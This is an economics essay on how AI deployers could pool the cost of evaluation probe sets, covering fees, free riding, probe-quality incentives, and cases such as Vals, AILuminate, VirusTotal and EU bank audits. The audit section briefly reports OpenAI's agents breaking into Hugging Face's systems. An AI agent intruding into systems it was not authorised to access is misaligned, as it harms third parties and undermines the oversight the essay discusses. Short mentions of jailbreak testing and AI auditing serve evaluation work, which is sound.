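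In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok writes that refund bonuses work, and presents them as a challenge to Samuelson's view that decentralised pricing cannot supply public goods optimally. The bonuses clearly help, but a third of the projects still failed under the best of the three schemes, even though the projects were worth twice their cost on average.

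Offering a bonus may also persuade people that a project is sound. In later work, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that sponsors of strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. A deployer that cannot inspect the probes before pledging might find that signal useful.

### Keeping results from those who don't pay

A fee works only if outsiders cannot get the benefit for free, and test results are hard to keep from them.

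If outsiders get a share s of the set's value without paying, the 100 deployers will pay only for the rest, and the most a fee can raise falls to $2.5 million × (1 − s). Once s exceeds 20%, no fee can cover the set's $2 million cost.

Exclusion can be temporary. Onyeze and colleagues mention delaying the release of data as one way to exclude people. If the benefit of a set arrives evenly over a year and the pool publishes its results after ten months, outsiders get a sixth of the benefit. A fee of about $33,300, paid by 60 members, then covers the cost. If the delay were shorter than about nine and a half months, no fee would cover it. A set costing $1 million would need a delay of only about five months.

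Even under a strict embargo, outsiders benefit when a provider repairs its system for everyone. Exclusion therefore works better for results about particular services, such as which resellers serve the wrong model.

The first argument for publication is that informing one more deployer costs little. In a passage that Norman's draft quotes, Samuelson similarly asked why anyone should keep a family from watching a television programme when an extra viewer costs nothing. Publication would also reach people who cannot join a pool, such as patients of a clinic whose chatbot gives dangerous advice. It would put more of a provider's sales at risk and let outsiders look for mistakes in the tests.

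A pool that publishes all its results immediately may have none to publish the following year, because deployers can use them without paying. Keeping results private for a few months is better for the public than having no tests.

A pool could publish serious safety faults immediately and reserve capability comparisons for its members. The public has the most to gain from the safety results, while the comparisons help members choose what to buy. Outsiders would still get the safety results for free, so this would work only if the comparisons were valuable enough to make joining worthwhile.

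### Public funding

Public money would remove the need to exclude anyone. Norman notes that fixed fees are no longer the best arrangement if the designer can compel people to take part or has outside resources. For the $2 million set, public funding would recover the $382,000 of surplus that the fee loses. But taxes discourage some useful activity. Counting only the 100 deployers, public funding beats the fee if each dollar of tax does less than about 19 cents of this harm. Benefits to customers and other outsiders would strengthen the case for public funding.

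The case for public funding is also stronger for a $3 million probe set, which no fee can cover. It would create a surplus of about $2 million and would be worthwhile even if raising each tax dollar did 60 cents of harm. The government could instead charge each of the 100 deployers a compulsory $30,000, but about 30 of them would pay more than the set is worth to them.

A public funder, however, loses the information that fees provide. If 58 deployers pay $34,500 each, that is good evidence that the set is worth its cost. If deployers get the set free, they have an incentive to call it valuable, and a government could keep paying for probes that hardly anyone uses.

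A partial grant would preserve some of that evidence. If the pool published its results after six months, a fee of $25,000 would attract about 50 members and raise $1.25 million. A grant of $750,000 would cover the rest of the $2 million, and the government could make it conditional on enough deployers paying the fee.

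## Getting members to contribute good probes

A pool cannot buy some of the probes it needs, such as questions based on a hospital's own patient records, so it can let members contribute probes instead of paying fees. But the pool cannot see what a probe cost to make, how good it is, or whether the member kept better ones for itself.

Members are often least willing to share their best probes. Suppose a bank's chatbot reads out one customer's balance to another. The bank can turn the incident into a probe within an hour, and the probe may catch a fault that outside authors would never think of. But if the bank contributes it, the other members, some of them rivals, learn that the bank had this failure. The probe may also identify the customer and show how the bank tests its systems.

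A host can hide contributors' names and change details in their probes, though members may still guess the source if only one of them runs a mortgage chatbot. The host could also keep a probe in a private reserve and share only the results.

Requiring a set number of probes from each member makes withholding easier. If every member must contribute 50 probes, the bank can have a language model write 50 routine questions for almost nothing, without sharing any of its incidents.

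### Access that grows with contributions

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, worked out how to reward participants for contributing data. In federated learning, several organisations train one model on their combined data. Each wants an accurate model but has to pay for the data it collects.

If everyone gets the full model regardless of what they contribute, only the organisation with the lowest costs collects any data, and it collects no more than it would alone. The same would happen with probes. If one of the ten deployers with $500,000 at stake could write probes for $400 each instead of $500, it would write about 253 and the other nine would write none.

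This is the same crowding out as with donated probes, because free data replaces a member's own effort one for one. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore make the benefit depend on the contribution:

1. Up to the amount that a member would have collected alone, it gets only the benefit of its own data.
2. Beyond that amount, each further data point earns the member slightly more benefit than it costs to collect.
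3. Once this graded benefit reaches what the whole pool can offer, the member gets everything.

In equilibrium, each member contributes until it has full access, so the pool withholds nothing. If the pool knows the members' costs, this rule collects as much data as any rule can while leaving members at least as well off as they would be alone. If it does not know the costs, it has to leave members an information rent, which is the extra benefit they keep because only they know their costs.

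For the ten deployers, however, this rule collects far too many probes. A deployer's own 230 probes save it $450,000, so the pool can offer at most another $50,000 of protection. Offering about $500 of protection per extra probe induces each member to write 100 more. The pool ends up with 3,300 probes, when the efficient number is 461. Each member nets about $335,000, the same as it would alone, because the whole gain from sharing is spent on producing more probes. Karimireddy and colleagues chose the rule to give users the best possible model, but a pool that serves its members should require fewer probes.

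Suppose the pool instead runs the full set for any deployer that contributes 46 good probes, and runs nothing for the others. Each deployer then spends about $23,000 and nets $472,000, so it has a strong reason to contribute. If they differ in size, the host could run a larger share of the set for members that contribute more.

The rule can also help deployers that are too small to test alone. If each of the ten had only $40,000 at stake, the pool could ask each for 21 probes. But if nobody else contributes, 21 probes cost a deployer more than they save, so all ten might wait for others to go first. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform contribute some data itself. In this example, ten probes from the host would make contributing worthwhile even for the first member.

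All of this assumes that all contributions are equally good. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a significant limitation, and also assume that members do not submit fake data. Data points from the same source may be nearly interchangeable, but 46 versions of one question are worth much less than 46 different probes. A pool that grades access therefore needs a way to measure quality.

### When members can make up their contributions

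If the pool checked only the number of probes each member submitted, a deployer could submit 46 worthless ones. It would save $23,000 and lose less than $3,000 of protection, because the other nine members would still supply 414 good probes.

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, study this kind of cheating in a simple case. Each member wants to estimate the same unknown average and pays for every measurement. When there are more than four members, the mechanism gives each one an unaltered sample of the others' data and adds random noise to the rest. The mechanism adds more noise the further the member's own average is from that of the unaltered sample. A member that invents numbers, or takes a few measurements and generates more from them, is likely to be further off and so to get worse data back.

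Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and the total cost of errors and data collection is at most twice the lowest possible. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to much more general data. In its experiments with text and images, members that padded their data with generative model output scored worse than honest ones.

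These methods suit probes badly because they assume that all members' data come from the same distribution. A clinic's probes about dosage tables differ from a bank's because the clinic sees different faults, and a mechanism that penalises differences would discourage the most original contributions. The methods also need other honest members whose data can be used for comparison. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that if nobody else has collected any data, made-up data can earn the same payment as real data.

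But unlike members estimating an unknown average, a pool can run a probe on systems with known faults.

### Testing a probe before accepting it

A good probe should separate sound systems from faulty ones. To test this, the host can create faulty systems, as Lu and colleagues did when they rounded the weights of Devstral. If the host runs open models on its own computers, no provider sees the probes. A probe that sound systems fail probably has a broken scoring rule, like the SWE-bench Verified tests that rejected correct repairs. A probe that all the faulty systems pass is harder to judge, because it may detect a fault that none of them has.

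The host should also check whether a new probe overlaps with existing ones. Comparing the wording catches copies but misses paraphrases, so it is better to compare which systems fail each probe. If the same systems always fail both probes, the second adds little. This comparison requires many varied systems. With only five, there are just 32 possible patterns of passes and failures, so unrelated probes will often match by chance.

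How systems perform in use is the most relevant evidence of a probe's quality, but it takes time to collect. The pool could hold back part of a contributor's credit for six months and see whether systems that failed the contributor's probe also caused trouble for members. But members may drop a system that fails, and then nobody finds out whether it would have caused trouble.

### Checking the quality that contributors claim

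Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, combine such a check with an auction. Sellers state a price and the quality of their data. The buyer chooses the seller with the lowest price per unit of information, agrees to pay the runner-up's rate, and tests the data on delivery. If the data are worse than claimed, the buyer voids the contract and pays nothing.

Suppose one author asks $500 per probe for probes that each have a 1% chance of finding a fault, and another asks $800 per probe for probes with a 2% chance. The second author wins because their price per expected detection is $40,000, compared with the first author's $50,000. They receive $1,000 per probe, which works out to the first author's price of $50,000 per expected detection. A pool could instead give them the same amount as credit towards access.

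The winner has a reason to exaggerate its probes' detection rate, and a small delivery makes this hard to detect. If it delivers 100 probes and the host runs them on one faulty system, a truthful author should average two detections, and one that claimed double its real rate should average one. Rejecting deliveries with no detections would reject the truthful author 13% of the time and catch the exaggerator only 37% of the time. If the host ran the probes on 20 faulty systems and required at least 30 detections in total, it would reject the truthful author about 4% of the time and accept the exaggerator about 2% of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent, which is optimistic because the host uses the same probes on every system.

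Hu and colleagues recommend a lenient test, because a test that simply compares measured quality with the claim can reject honest sellers about half the time. They prove that under the lenient test, sellers do nearly as well as possible by reporting almost truthfully, and that the remaining distortion disappears as the sample grows. But they treat each seller's quality as fixed, whereas a pool member can choose to put in less effort or send its second-best probes.

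Free samples would not solve this. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) finds that sellers may offer none, partly because a buyer that knows the data are good needs less data. With enough competition, every seller offers as many samples as the rules allow. However, the model assumes that sellers cannot choose which samples to show. A deployer applying to join a pool could show its ten best probes and later contribute much worse ones. Even if the host picked samples at random from the applicant's files, the applicant would still decide which probes to put in them.

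### Paying for probes or for new faults

Payment can also make good probes worth contributing. Suppose a routine probe costs a member $20 to write, and a probe based on one of its own incidents costs $500, including the cost of revealing the incident. The routine probe has a 0.1% chance of detecting a fault that the existing set misses, and the incident probe has a 10% chance. The table uses illustrative figures to show the member's expected profit per probe under two payment rules. Payment could again take the form of credit.

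| | Routine probe | Incident probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 | $500 |
| Profit if the pool pays $50 per probe | $30 | −$450 |
| Profit if the pool pays $6,000 per newly detected fault | −$14 | $100 |

If the pool pays per probe, a member with $10,000 to spend writes 500 routine probes. The pool pays $25,000 for them, and they find half a new fault on average. If the pool pays per new fault instead, the member writes 20 incident probes. On average, these find two new faults, for which the pool pays $12,000.

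Paying per fault also discourages members from withholding probes, because another member may report the same fault first. But it makes income uncertain. A member that writes 20 incident probes has a 12% chance of earning nothing, which a small clinic may be unwilling to risk. Members also stop earning once providers repair their systems and the probes find no new faults, even though the threat of testing may be keeping those systems sound. The pool could reduce this problem by also paying for faults detected in older systems or deliberately altered copies.

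### VirusTotal's rule for security companies

VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, has required contributions in kind for ten years. Anyone can send it a suspicious file and see the results from many companies' antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies receive new samples of malicious software in return. Until 2016, companies could pay for the data without taking part in the scanning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. Critics cited in SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* said that some newer companies used the results as their own detection engine while criticising the older companies that supplied them.

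VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016) that scanning companies had to add their own scanner to its public service to receive the others' results. New scanners also needed certification or independent reviews that followed the best practices of an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization.

The newer companies responded in different ways. According to Arab News' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016), Cylance had given up the results two weeks earlier because it did not want to share its technology. SentinelOne lost access against its will and bought or built a replacement feed. Some companies said they didn't share because of competition. Industry executives said others relied entirely on VirusTotal and feared that contributing would expose this.

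CrowdStrike negotiated, and VirusTotal added its scanner on 25 August 2016 (VirusTotal, 2016). SecurityWeek's *Machine Learning CrowdStrike Joins VirusTotal* describes CrowdStrike as the first of the newer companies to meet both requirements. Cylance changed its mind and joined in July 2017, with a review by an outside tester (VirusTotal, 2017).

The timing suggests that the rule worked, at least for companies that valued the results. But joining also brought publicity, and SentinelOne's replacement feed shows that exclusion has less effect when members can get similar data elsewhere. The head of the testing company AV-TEST predicted that companies without access would detect less malware, while Cylance said it had not suffered, but neither offered measurements.

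A scanner has two advantages over a list of probes as a contribution. A company can share the scanner's verdicts without revealing how it works, and the company cannot choose to scan only the easy files. A probe pool could also let members keep their probes secret by running the probes themselves and contributing only the verdicts. The pool would then have to trust those verdicts, or check some of them on systems with known faults.

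Even a scanner can leave out a company's best work, though. VirusTotal warns that some products' detection features may not work in its environment. The verdicts are also not all independent, since some companies license one another's technology. Companies had long complained about copying too, and Arab News mentions that at least one victim had retaliated with sabotage.

The entry requirements also drew criticism from SecurityWeek, which argued that established companies controlled them and that they would effectively exclude most newer ones. CrowdStrike joined less than four months later, which makes that prediction look too pessimistic, but the same concern applies to probes. If a pool's founders decide which contributions count as good, they can set a standard that suits their own probes and keeps rivals out.

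VirusTotal (2025) still offers no access tier to security companies that contribute no detections. Its new tier for contributors includes a free feed of "blindspots", presumably threats that their own scanners miss, and discounts that depend on how much they contribute. The feed is a clever reward because it is most useful to a company that has contributed a real scanner. A probe pool could similarly tell each member which faults its own probes missed and other members' probes caught.

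## Pooled evaluation arrangements in practice

Organisations in several industries already share the work of checking their suppliers, and some have begun to do so for AI. But deployers seldom run these pools alone. Providers, investors and regulators supply much of the money and set many of the rules, so these cases are only a rough test of the theory.

### Law firms and the Vals reports

The closest match to a pool of deployers is the group of eight law firms that contributed to Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025. The firms wrote more than 500 questions based on their everyday work, with ideal answers and marking criteria. Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems, used the questions to test four legal products and a group of independent lawyers, who did not know they were part of a study.

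The organisers wanted to save firms from repeating one another's tests. Only the largest firms can afford to try several products side by side. According to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*, firms were doing "a ton of work" just to check that the products functioned.

The firms contributed questions and advice, and Vals published the scores, so a firm that contributed nothing could read the same results as one that wrote dozens of questions. Contributors still benefited more, because they helped choose the tasks and the questions reflected their own work. Some may also have wanted publicity, but four of the eight stayed anonymous.

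Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw at any time before publication. They entered 25 combinations of product and task and withdrew five. LexisNexis withdrew three of these after Vals had written the report, and told Artificial Lawyer that the timing had not worked (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Buyers cannot tell whether a vendor withdrew because of scheduling or a poor score. If poor scores are part of the reason, the published averages overstate how well the products perform as a group. Only one product remained in research on company filings, and it scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%.

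A second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covered legal research in October 2025. Six named law firms helped write its 200 questions, and no vendor received a copy beforehand. Legaltech Hub had expected the report to include LexisNexis and all four vendors from the first one, but none of the five appears in it. The headline of Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. The four products that took part, ChatGPT and three from smaller companies, scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%. With 200 questions, a score in that range has a sampling error of up to three percentage points, so the results barely distinguish the products from one another.

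A law firm choosing between the leading research products therefore learned nothing about them from the second report. Vals tests only products whose makers agree to it, but law firms, as paying customers, could run the shared questions through their own subscriptions if their contracts allow it, or refuse to buy from vendors that will not take part.

Vals has also become less dependent on contributed questions. By October 2026, it was creating many of its benchmarks itself, according to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Sacra's *Vals AI*, a profile for investors, reports that the company raised $40 million in August 2026. Vals's income raises a question about its independence, because it disclosed in both reports that at least one participant was a customer.

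Some firms test alone and publish the results. Allens, an Australian law firm, puts 30 questions from ten practice areas to leading models each year, and Linklaters runs a similar test on English law. This resembles a voluntary payment scheme in which one large party ends up supplying everyone else, although Allens may value the publicity more than the results.

### The case for public legal benchmarks

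*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) argues that law needs far more public testing of this kind. It calls legal AI *illegible*, meaning that little public information exists about how well the commonly used systems work. In one academic study, a Thomson Reuters research tool gave false answers to 33% of the questions. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Outsiders cannot explain the difference because they do not know what questions the company used.

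Lawyers have a professional duty to understand the tools they use, and courts need similar knowledge to write sensible rules. Lacking it, some courts have required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, however harmless.

Guha and colleagues find a weakness in every likely organiser. Vendors have the money and skill but can choose tasks that suit their products. Academics often cannot access the products, and journals reward a new benchmark more than the tenth update of an old one. Public bodies have the right mandate but often lack technical staff. Law firms know what the work involves, but firms that need the same tools usually compete for the same clients. A firm that finds a better tool therefore gains by keeping quiet about it.

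The Vals reports suggest that this rivalry does not always prevent cooperation, since competing firms wrote questions for a public test. But they did not contribute the results of their own trials, which would have revealed more about their plans.

A consortium could divide the cost, but Guha and colleagues expect large and small firms to want different things from it. The largest firms might form their own, better-funded group. If everyone joined one group, it might focus its tests on high-volume corporate work and neglect the needs of legal aid lawyers. Members might also demand an embargo on results to stop outsiders from free riding.

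Eviction rules differ between American counties and change over time, which adds to a pool's cost. A pool with members in more places needs more probes, so its cost grows with its membership, and large voluntary pools do worst under those conditions.

Guha and colleagues recommend different evaluation arrangements for different budgets. A rich institution could run the whole evaluation itself, as NIST has done for face recognition since 1994. With about a tenth of that money, it could coordinate a consortium in which public bodies lead the choice of tasks, academics set the procedures, law firms contribute money and expertise, and developers give technical help. With about a hundredth, it should fund narrow tests of tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

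A recent project by Vals and NextLadder Ventures, which tested 23 models on ordinary people's civil legal problems, fits the last of these recommendations. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported in November 2026 that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services.

Guha and colleagues make an argument about incentives without new data, but one of their examples shows why vendors should not control what gets published. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of models, let a few preferred companies test many versions privately and release only the best. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a sampling error of three percentage points, the best score will on average be about 4.6 points too high. That is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the second Vals report.

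Publishing the questions as well as the scores causes other problems. LegalBench is an open set of legal reasoning tasks, and Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* covers 149 models. On 1 October 2026, the top three scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. A law firm cannot use these results to decide which of the three to buy, whether the scores are close because of leaked questions, faulty answers or real ability.

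### AILuminate and its mixed membership

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, is much larger. Gimlet Labs (2026), a company that joined in June, reported more than 125 members and affiliates. Many are interested mainly in MLCommons' tests of computer hardware. The consortium's *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes it as a nonprofit that has sponsors and welcomes more funding.

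AILuminate's stated purposes include informing purchasers. MLCommons says it has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts in each language. Several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons then divided them between the two sets. MLCommons released only a tenth of the practice prompts openly and gives out the rest on request.

Providers help to design the test described in *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), which lists contributors from Meta and Google DeepMind as well as from universities and the European Commission's AI Office. When providers pay for such a test, deployers have less need to, so free riding among deployers matters less. But providers have an incentive to design a test that their own systems can pass.

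AILuminate's grades do not show that this has happened, but they need careful reading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades in ordinary use. Every model tested did worse against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so a deployer with a public chatbot needs both results.

The benchmark was still available in September 2026, and the menu of MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* lists a working group for financial services. If banks use that group to write probes for their own work, it could be closer to a deployers' pool than the general benchmark is.

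A newer alliance also mixes buyers and sellers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, launched it on 25 September with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI. The alliance's index combines three benchmarks, some from partners, to measure how well AI agents find and fix security flaws. IBM and NVIDIA release their own models, so they may both contribute to the index and be evaluated by it.

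### How European banks audit cloud companies together

European financial firms were sharing audits before anyone shared AI probes. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group with other institutions in 2017. Banks and insurers in the group send their own auditors to examine a cloud company together, and each uses the findings in its own risk assessment. Google Cloud has described one of these audits, conducted in 2020. The auditors inspect security controls rather than an AI system's answers, but the economics are similar because many customers need to check the same supplier.

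The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing let banks organise audits jointly with other clients of the same provider, partly to reduce the burden on the clients and the provider. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and a Commission regulation under it also accepts pooled audits. Each bank remains responsible for deciding whether a pooled audit covers what it needs.

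That responsibility changes the decision to join. In the earlier game, a deployer netted $494,000 by leaving the pool of ten and $472,000 by staying. If a regulator required every deployer outside the pool to buy 230 probes of its own, leaving would net about $384,000, even with access to all the pool's results, so the deployer would stay. Membership can therefore remain voluntary as long as the rule stops deployers from relying on work they did not help to pay for.

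### The plan for hospital laboratories

American hospitals have had more trouble pooling evaluations. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues, several of them leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, proposed a public–private partnership. Its laboratories would test medical AI and share the reports widely, so that each hospital would not have to start its evaluation from scratch.

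The coalition's members included large hospital systems and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that small developers might have to submit their products to laboratories run by their competitors, and federal health officials distanced themselves from the coalition. In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance that asks hospitals to check and monitor AI tools locally. The laboratories were supposed to reduce this repeated work.

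Free riding could have weakened the plan, since widely shared reports would have helped hospitals that paid nothing. But the political dispute came first, and it was over control of the laboratories, not their funding.

The table compares these pools with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI providers.

| Pool | Who pays | Who holds the tests | Who sees the results | Who can be kept out | How it has fared |
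|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals legal reports | Law firms give questions; Vals has investors and customers | Vals | Everyone | Nobody, from the scores | Two reports in 2025; leading vendors missing from the second |
| AILuminate | Members and sponsors of MLCommons | MLCommons | Everyone | Outsiders, from the hidden prompts | Still on offer in September 2026 |
| Collaborative Cloud Audit Group | Participating banks and insurers | Their auditors | Participants | Other customers | Has audited large providers; EU rules accept the method |
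| Health AI laboratories | Public–private partnership, as proposed | Laboratories | Hospitals generally, as proposed | Few, if reports spread widely | Lost federal support; guidance followed in 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI providers | Mostly each provider | Mostly members | Deployers and other non-members | Members agreed to share information in March 2025 |

### Providers that test one another

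The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They support outside research through a safety fund and exchange information under a voluntary agreement, but Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published their findings. Each company kept control of its tests but had to send the questions to a competitor's system. This avoided some duplicated effort and exposed each company's models to tests that its own staff had not designed.

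Deployers benefited from the published findings without paying. However, the two companies decided what to test and what to publish, and each knew that the other could retaliate if treated harshly. Neither was choosing a supplier, so neither had a deployer's reason to check whether a system could do a particular job. Such exchanges can reveal faults that matter to everyone, but a hospital cannot rely on them to test a system on its dosage tables.

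### How well the cases fit the theory

Hosted probes are the feature of the theory that appears most consistently in practice. Vals and MLCommons both withhold their main test questions from vendors until the test, and neither gives outsiders the full set. Outside funding from investors, sponsors or governments is also common.

The evidence on group size is less clear. Six to eight law firms wrote the questions for Vals, which fits the prediction that few will contribute when everyone can read the results. MLCommons has more than 125 members and affiliates, but they join for many reasons, so its size does not show that a hundred deployers would pay for a shared probe set. Anchor members matter in some cases, as when Deutsche Börse started the cloud audits and Vals organised the law firms.

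None of the cases is a good test of the advice to join before values are known. The law firms wrote their questions before they saw any scores, but they already knew what work they wanted AI to do. They also signed nothing like the long contracts in the theory.

Free riding is also hard to distinguish from other reasons for not contributing. A law firm that contributed nothing to Vals may have hoped that others would do the work, or it may have worried about client confidentiality or had no lawyers to spare. Vals could help to distinguish these reasons by withholding the scores from non-contributors for six months. If many more firms then offered questions, free riding would be the likely explanation, but if the number of contributing firms stayed at six, the others probably had different reasons. Nobody appears to have tried such an embargo.

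### One evaluator for many deployers

A host that tests on behalf of a pool resembles a bank. Douglas Diamond, in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984), asked why savers lend through banks instead of lending directly to businesses. If m savers fund one business and checking on it costs K, they spend mK when each does its own checking. An appointed monitor spends only K, but the savers also need a way to make sure that it does the work. If that costs D, delegation is cheaper whenever

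K + D < mK.

For ten deployers that would each spend $115,000 on probes, sharing one host is cheaper as long as keeping that host honest costs less than about $1.04 million.

In Diamond's model, savers do not monitor the bank. The bank promises them a fixed repayment and suffers a penalty if it pays less. Even a careful bank may fall short through bad luck if it has only one loan, but its average return becomes predictable as it adds independent loans. It then rarely suffers the penalty, and the cost of delegation per loan falls towards zero.

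No published study appears to apply this model to probes, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a careful host runs 230 probes on each system and misses 10% of the faults, while a lazy one runs half as many and misses 32%. If there is one faulty system and a host pays a penalty for missing the fault, the careful host pays 10% of the time and the lazy one escapes the penalty 68% of the time. If there are 40 faulty systems and a host pays only for eight or more misses, the careful host pays about 4% of the time, and the lazy one escapes about as rarely.

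This works only if missed faults are eventually discovered and are independent of one another. If all 40 systems use the same underlying model, even a careful host could miss the same hard-to-detect fault in all of them. A pool could also check the host directly, for example by asking it to test altered systems whose faults the members already know.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could punish poor work by revoking an auditor's accreditation. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they know the work well but might also benefit if there were more of it.

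An honest evaluator can still fail if it has too little access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

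Goyal and colleagues also measured how well extra data can replace inside access. In their experiments, an auditor estimating unfairness between two groups gained more from extra queries and computing than from seeing inside a model. Inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answers for others. They used small, specially trained models for both tasks, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, the results suggest that a pool with ordinary customer access can improve its answers to some questions, but not others, by paying for more queries and computing.

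### Who should pay the evaluator

In 2026, much of the debate about payment concerned *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. The government sets the safety outcomes, and the verifiers compete to check whether developers achieve them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster.

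AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several verification schemes. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a multiyear pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed.

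In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. This is the easiest arrangement to set up because the developer has the money and can provide access. But it also gives the verifier a reason to please the developer, since a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. They later added bonuses for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed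 several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors from a central fund.

A levy on providers is one way to pay for a central fund. Because the levy is compulsory, no provider can threaten to withhold money from an evaluator that finds a fault. In finance, listed companies and brokers already fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, and under DORA, European authorities charge the most important technology suppliers for the cost of overseeing them. But only a government can impose such a levy, and providers will probably pass part of it on to deployers.

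Deployers have better reasons than providers to want a strict evaluator, but if they pay voluntarily, they are likely to buy too few probes. State funding solves that problem and lets everyone use the results, but it depends on yearly budgets. Guha and colleagues treat NIST as a doubtful candidate for legal testing because of recent government cuts.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approves an unsafe developer risks its own capital, whereas a verifier does not. This would give the insurer a stake like the deployers', if it can estimate the risk and courts make developers pay for the harm.

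Brundage and colleagues want the industry to look urgently for alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry.

A state certificate would not replace a deployer's own probes, because it would cover outcomes the state chose. A law firm, for example, would still need to know whether the system could read a lease. If the certificate also reduced the deployer's liability, the deployer could have less incentive to test.

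### Competition law

Rivals that test their suppliers together can break competition law even if their aim is safety. Felstead examines this problem for AI developers and identifies four concerns: agreements to limit output, fix prices or divide markets, and exchanges of sensitive information. A pool of deployers raises similar concerns on the buyers' side and could also shut a supplier out of the market.

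*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a US Supreme Court case, involved an arrangement similar to a probe pool. A manufacturer complained that a gas-industry association had denied its burner a seal of approval after arbitrary tests. The association's members included utilities and competing manufacturers, and the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The court held that this would be an illegal boycott if the manufacturer proved its allegations.

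A pool can share test results without agreeing on what to do about them. In the earlier example, the provider repaired its system because all ten deployers would leave if the probes found a fault. With 90% detection, the repair is worthwhile for the provider only if at least nine would leave. An agreement to leave together would guarantee that number, but it is also the step most likely to look like a boycott. It is safer for each member to receive the same report and decide alone. Most would have good reason to leave anyway, although the provider might gamble that a few would stay.

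Sharing information is the other main risk. To choose the right number of probes, a pool needs to know what each member could lose, and that figure may reveal to rivals how much the member uses AI and for what. The usual safeguard is an independent host that collects the figures confidentially and gives members only totals or averages. Members should not discuss the prices they pay for AI or their plans to change supplier. Many trade associations also keep to a written agenda and have a lawyer attend meetings.

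A pool can reduce the risk of a boycott claim by publishing objective pass marks, applying them equally to every provider and letting providers challenge results. Under the theory, a pool should exclude deployers that do not pay, and a fee open to everyone on the same terms is usually easy to defend. Refusing a rival that is willing to pay is much riskier, especially if the rival cannot compete without the results.

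Small pools are less likely to raise competition concerns. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to harm competition if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. A pool of a few regional banks could meet that test, but a pool of a country's five largest banks might not.

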